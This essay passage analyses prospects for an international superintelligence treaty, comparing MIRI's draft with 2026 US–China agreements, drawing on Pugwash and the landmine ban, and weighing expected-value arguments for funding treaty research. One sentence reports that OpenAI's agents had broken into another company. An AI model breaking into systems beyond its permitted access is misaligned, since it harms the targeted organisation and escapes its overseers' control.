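Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House was using "super intelligence" as a new name for artificial intelligence in general, so the name does not indicate that the meeting would be about the subject of MIRI's draft.

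The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agenda on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

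Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares Bessent's account with the vaguer Chinese one. The state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The principle wasn't entirely new, since Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

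In the table below, *adopted* means governments have formally agreed to a proposal, even if the agreement isn't legally binding. *Discussed* means officials have put it on an agenda, and *absent* means neither has happened.

| Element | MIRI's draft | Nearest international action by November 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity limited | Any step towards superintelligence | US–China statement on military decisions | Limit on development absent; military principle adopted, on Bessent's account |
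| Threshold | 10²⁴ operations | None; some domestic laws have thresholds | Absent |
| Declarations | Register of chips and training runs | US–China channel for serious incidents | Register absent; incident warnings adopted |
| Testing | Technical staff can test models | US–China exchange of testing methods | Exchange discussed; joint testing absent |
| Inspection | Permanent monitoring and challenge inspections | None | Absent |
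| Deciding body | US–China council with vetoes | Council of Europe conference, UN panel | Forums adopted; power over AI development absent |
| Penalties | From sanctions to military strikes | None | Absent |
| Non-members | Almost no AI chips | American export controls, which no AI treaty requires | Absent |
| Exit | 12 months' notice and surrender of clusters | About three months' notice in the Council of Europe convention | Ordinary exit adopted; surrender absent |

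Governments have adopted some of the least demanding elements and none that would stop a company from training a model. Two of the entries resemble MIRI's ideas but are weak evidence of its influence. The United States began its broad controls on selling advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, three years before the draft, and the controls target a country that the draft would put in charge of the treaty. The two governments were still arguing over these controls in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

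The incident channel matches the research more closely, but governments could have arrived at the idea without it. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their treaty in stages, starting with measures to increase confidence and transparency, and a channel for warnings would fit the first stage well. However, any diplomat would know about the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The channel also followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, which may have prompted governments to act.

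### Pugwash and the landmine campaign

Advocates of treaty research often point to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately to discuss nuclear weapons. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first one, held in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957. At a Pugwash meeting in India in January 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences were dangerous because the other side would build more missiles in response. Eight years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences. MIRI's draft borrows some of that treaty's wording on verification.

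In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet documents and interviews to trace how the argument reached the Soviet leadership. Soviet scientists heard it from Americans, some came to accept it, and those with access to the leaders passed it on. This is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between a conference paper and a treaty, because it identifies the people who conveyed the idea.

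The main rival explanation is that Soviet interests changed. The defences around Moscow were expensive and didn't work well, and in 1969 the US Senate narrowly allowed a rival American system to go ahead. These pressures might have led Soviet leaders to want limits even without Pugwash. The timing supports this explanation, because the Soviet premier had rejected the scientists' argument two years earlier, when the American defence secretary made it to him in June 1967. But cost alone doesn't explain why Soviet officials came to see missile defences as a threat. Military and financial pressure probably made them want an agreement, and the scientists probably helped them see what it should limit.

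The campaign against landmines moved much faster. Six nonprofits started it in 1992. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister invited governments to return in 14 months to sign a ban, and 122 did. The campaigners took part in the negotiations and worked closely with the governments that drafted the text. In a 1998 article in *International Organization*, the political scientist Richard Price argued that they had changed which weapons governments considered acceptable.

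The sceptical explanation is that most of these governments gave up weapons they hardly needed. The United States, Russia and China, which thought they needed landmines, never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, because they feared a Russian attack. The campaign still led many countries to destroy their stockpiles and stop selling mines. A landmine ban is useful even if the great powers stay out, because each country that joins makes its own fields safer, whereas a ban on superintelligence would be nearly worthless without the United States and China.

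### The case for funding an unlikely treaty

Donors can accept all of this and still fund treaty research, because a small chance of a very large benefit may be worth paying for. Suppose a $5 million programme employs five researchers for five years. Suppose also that a working treaty would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and that the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. The treaty would then be worth $1 trillion. To break even, the programme has to raise the treaty's chances by:

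$5 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.000005, or one in 200,000

This ignores what the treaty itself would cost. Scher and colleagues admit that theirs would forgo useful AI, give up America's lead, risk exposing secrets and hurt financial markets. The money could also do some good elsewhere. The break-even point is very sensitive to both:

| Assumptions | Net value of the treaty | Increase needed to break even |
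|---|---|---|
| Treaty costs nothing | $1 trillion | 1 in 200,000 |
| Treaty costs $900 billion | $100 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| The same, and the $5 million could do $50 million of good elsewhere | $100 billion | 1 in 2,000 |
| Treaty costs $1.2 trillion | −$200 billion | No increase is enough |

Nobody could tell from the historical record whether five capable people had raised a treaty campaign's chance of success by even one in 2,000, though that sounds easy to achieve. Suppose 5 percent of treaty campaigns succeed, and a historian compares campaigns that had a research programme with campaigns that didn't. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of one in 200,000, she would need about 30 billion campaigns in each group. With 100 in each group, an optimistic number, the smallest increase she could detect with the same probability would be from 5 percent to about 17 percent,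 which is 24,000 times the increase the donor needs.

Critics say that an argument so hard to test against evidence can justify almost anything. A donor who believes the treaty would cost $1.2 trillion can justify spending $5 million to stop it, provided the money lowers its chances by one in 40,000. That donor and one who supports the treaty could go on paying for opposing reports indefinitely, each with a sound calculation.

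Larger stakes make this worse. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and a life is valued at $9.2 million, a figure American regulators have used, one percentage point is worth $736 trillion. The programme then has to improve the treaty's chances by only one in 147 million, and someone could claim that much for almost any report, however bad.

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. However little you believe him, he can always name a number large enough to make paying look like the better bet.

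Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offered a statistical answer in a 2011 essay on why donors shouldn't take such estimates literally. A rough calculation should shift our opinion only slightly from what we already know about similar projects. For example, suppose ordinary programmes return $1 of benefit per dollar, give or take $10. A back-of-the-envelope calculation for treaty research gives $1,000, give or take $1,000. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is:

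1 + (1,000 − 1) × 10² ÷ (10² + 1,000²) ≈ $1.10

The calculation is so unreliable that it adds only ten cents. That figure assumes that programmes' results follow a bell curve. If a few programmes do thousands of times better than the rest, as may be true in philanthropy, a high estimate deserves more weight.

Karnofsky later helped lead Open Philanthropy, and in 2016 he published the best-known defence of making risky grants, an approach he called *hits-based giving*. He wrote that a funder should be willing to back work with more than a 90 percent chance of failing if success would be valuable enough, because a few great successes can make up for many failures.

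This is a good defence of grants with a one in ten chance of success, and perhaps of those with a one in 200 chance, since a donor could fund 200 programmes for $1 billion and expect one to succeed. At one in 200,000, she would have to spend $1 trillion to expect one success, so she could never find out whether she was right. Funders who use this defence therefore need to believe that treaty research has a far better chance of success than the break-even calculation requires.

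Scher and colleagues argue that world leaders would act if they understood the danger, and would then need measures that had already been prepared. Funders can add that some of the research is useful without a treaty. Better chip tracking would help enforce export controls, for example, and a company could use a secure inspection method to reassure its customers.

Those claims are easier to check than a claimed change of one in 200,000. If a programme has even a one in 200 chance of shaping a treaty, officials should show some interest long before they sign anything. They might ask for a briefing, lend an inspector for a trial or send back objections to a clause. A donor can write down at the start how much of this she expects within five years. If no government has asked the researchers for anything by then, she should lower her estimate, however large the benefit in the calculation.
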